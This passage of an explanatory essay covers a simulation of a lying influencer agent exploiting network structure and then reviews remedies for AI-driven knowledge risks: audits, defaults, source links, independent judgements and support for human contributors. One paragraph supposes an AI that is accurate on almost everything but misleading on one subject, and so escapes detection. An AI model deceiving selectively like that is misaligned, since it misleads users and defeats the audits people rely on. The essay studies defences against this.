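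Kainz and colleagues varied how the other 49 agents choose their partners, which produced three types of network. In a small-world network, agents have close groups of contacts, but a few steps connect any two agents. In a ring, they talk mostly to neighbours along a chain. In a dense network, they talk to anyone. The agents talked about either the agent they already knew most about or one chosen at random, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times.

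| Network | Influencer's reputation, familiar subjects | Influencer's reputation, random subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Often above 0.95, commonly above 0.6 | About 0.1 |
| Ring | Sometimes near 1, but often below 0.2 | About 0.2 |
| Dense | Usually between 0.5 and 0.95 | About 0.1 |

With familiar subjects, an ordinary agent that always lied typically ended with a reputation of about 0.4, so the influencer's methods greatly improved its reputation in the small-world and dense networks. In the ring, the influencer succeeded only when it was in direct contact with most of the other agents. Agents further along the chains could compare information without it, and the network often split into believers and doubters.

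The small-world network was the most vulnerable, although its members often had doubts. An agent that caught the influencer lying lowered its opinion for a while, then returned to its neighbors' view. Because these doubts came at different times, the group always appeared to agree. In the dense network, opinions hardly fluctuated, and the agents slowly settled on the same wrong answer.

When agents talked about randomly chosen subjects, the influencer stayed central, taking part in about as many conversations as before, but the others no longer believed it. Agents start with a neutral opinion of 0.5 about each other, so its reputation of 0.1 means that they had recognised it as dishonest and not merely stopped paying attention. Talking about many different agents had taught them who was honest, which probably helped them decide whose opinion of the influencer to trust.

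In the small-world network, the influencer's average reputation fell even when only a quarter of the agents chose subjects at random. Those agents judged the influencer most accurately, but the other agents' judgments also improved. The effect was weaker in the dense network. In the ring, the influencer's average reputation was low whatever share of agents chose at random.

These results need not conflict with Rosvall and Sneppen's models, in which random interests help hubs to form. Hubs form in those models because well-connected agents are useful relays of news, whereas Kainz and colleagues measured whether others believe the agent that holds their attention. Random interests can make an agent central as a relay and still prevent it from monopolising attention or belief.

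In the prophet model, part of each interest memory is fixed, so the prophet can never hold more than 1 − 1/η of the whole, apart from its own fixed entry. This limit is 90% at η = 10 and 50% at η = 2. At η = 1 the prophet has no special power, although large hubs still form. Outside noise that introduces random names should weaken a prophet for the same reason.

Kainz and colleagues recommend that people diversify the topics they engage with. This goes well beyond what they simulated, because a "topic" in their simulation is always another agent's honesty. Reading about gardening as well as politics would not obviously reveal which political source is lying, but discussing how reliable various sources have been might. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably to keep comparing people, publications and AI systems with one another instead of discussing only what one AI has said.

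A dishonest AI could also be harder to catch than the simulated influencer, which never tells the truth and gives off signs of lying. An AI that was right about almost everything but misleading on one subject would have an excellent and mostly deserved reputation. Kainz and colleagues included only one manipulator and kept every agent's honesty fixed, so their simulation can't show what happens when a trusted source becomes dishonest.

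### What could limit the damage

Measures against these dangers act at different steps, from the AI's own faults to what people contribute afterwards.

| Measure | Step it acts on | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Finding faults in the source | Auditors have tested news answers on a large scale; continuous monitoring is a proposal |
| Choice of default | Choosing a source | Indirect, from models and market data |
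| Links to originals | Checking an answer | Audits show faulty sourcing, and browsing records show few visits |
| Independent judgements | Forming a belief | Tested on ten sets of decisions |
| Support for human contributors | Adding to shared knowledge | Theory supports it; specific policies are proposals |

#### Audits from outside

One large audit shows that people outside the AI companies can find faults across several systems at once. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 18 countries and 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and major errors of fact in 20% (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*).

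These assistants date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The BBC had run a similar test earlier, and the EBU and BBC report that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% across the comparable parts of the two studies. The publicity may have helped, but the companies were improving their models anyway. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* describes a call for independent monitoring to continue, which makes sense because a company can replace the model behind a product overnight.

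Journalists can recognise a wrong date or a missing source more easily than a consistent slant. An auditor can look for a slant by asking a system matching questions about opposing sides, or by changing one instruction and comparing the results, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with their copy of Grok's explanation feature. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers, which could show how a slant affects people's beliefs as well as whether it exists. Any audit can still miss a hidden aim that affects the answers to only a few unusual questions, because the auditor has to think of asking them.

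Auditing is more worthwhile when there is one central source, because finding and fixing a single fault helps all its users. Auditing a thousand small sources as thoroughly would take far more work.

#### Defaults and the number of systems

Prompting phone owners to choose an assistant would remove the preinstalled one's head start. That head start can be decisive in the endorsement model, though the rise and fall in visits to Copilot's website suggests that defaults matter less in practice.

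More evenly matched assistants would limit an owner's power more than they would prevent shared errors, because rival models often make the same mistakes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for variety among the models themselves, which a choice of brands doesn't guarantee. Developers could also build specialised local systems or retrain more slowly, both of which help under certain conditions in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of AI aggregation.

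#### Links to the original

A link lets readers check an answer and can bring the original author visitors, but only if it leads to the right place. The broadcasters' audit found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers. Even good links do little for readers who don't click them, and ChatGPT users rarely did in the browsing records that Shi and colleagues studied.

A few careful readers can still protect the rest if they publish the errors they find. Links are therefore more useful for helping journalists and specialists hold an AI to account than as a check for every reader. They can also give false comfort, because a linked article written with the same AI's help can look like independent confirmation of its answer.

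#### Judging before asking

People can compare an AI's answer with a judgement the AI hasn't influenced. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested one way of doing this on ten sets of decisions. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice before deciding.

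The gain came from the AI's answer being accepted more often, which is a little awkward for anyone hoping to limit an AI's influence. The AI was right 77% of the time, but people who saw its answer as advice tended to stick to their own first answer even when the AI was right. Separate judgements reduced that resistance, but also let through more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tie-breaker rejected its answer in only 47% of cases, whereas people who received it as advice rejected it in 80%. Separate judgements therefore improved results with a fairly good AI, but the usual arrangement of showing people its answer as advice might work better with a much worse one.

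A second opinion also has to be independent. Another copy of the same model adds little, and so does a colleague who asked the same AI without saying so. Someone checking whether a supplier is reliable would learn more from a customer's own experience than from five more summaries of the same reviews.

#### Keeping people contributing

In their knowledge-collapse model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that better sharing of human knowledge always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely. Kallel and El Louadi also favour this remedy. It would be useful even if no collapse were coming.

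Limiting the AI itself is much harder to justify. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a two-stage policy based on the model, with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. Policymakers would have to set the cap without knowing how much people reduce their effort, and Kallel and El Louadi consider the policy politically infeasible. The cap would also reduce one danger by increasing another, since it would deliberately add errors to a source that many people share.

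Paying contributors is a more modest proposal. In DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, Barbara Massing, the German broadcaster's director general, calls for political regulation and for creators to get a fair share of what AI companies earn from their work. Payments could keep a newsroom open, but they would probably do less for volunteers who answer strangers' questions, because many of these volunteers want recognition or company. It may matter more to them that an AI names the person whose answer it used and sends some readers back to the discussion. Employers could similarly have staff use AI where colleagues can see it, since people who did so remained more willing to ask those colleagues for help.
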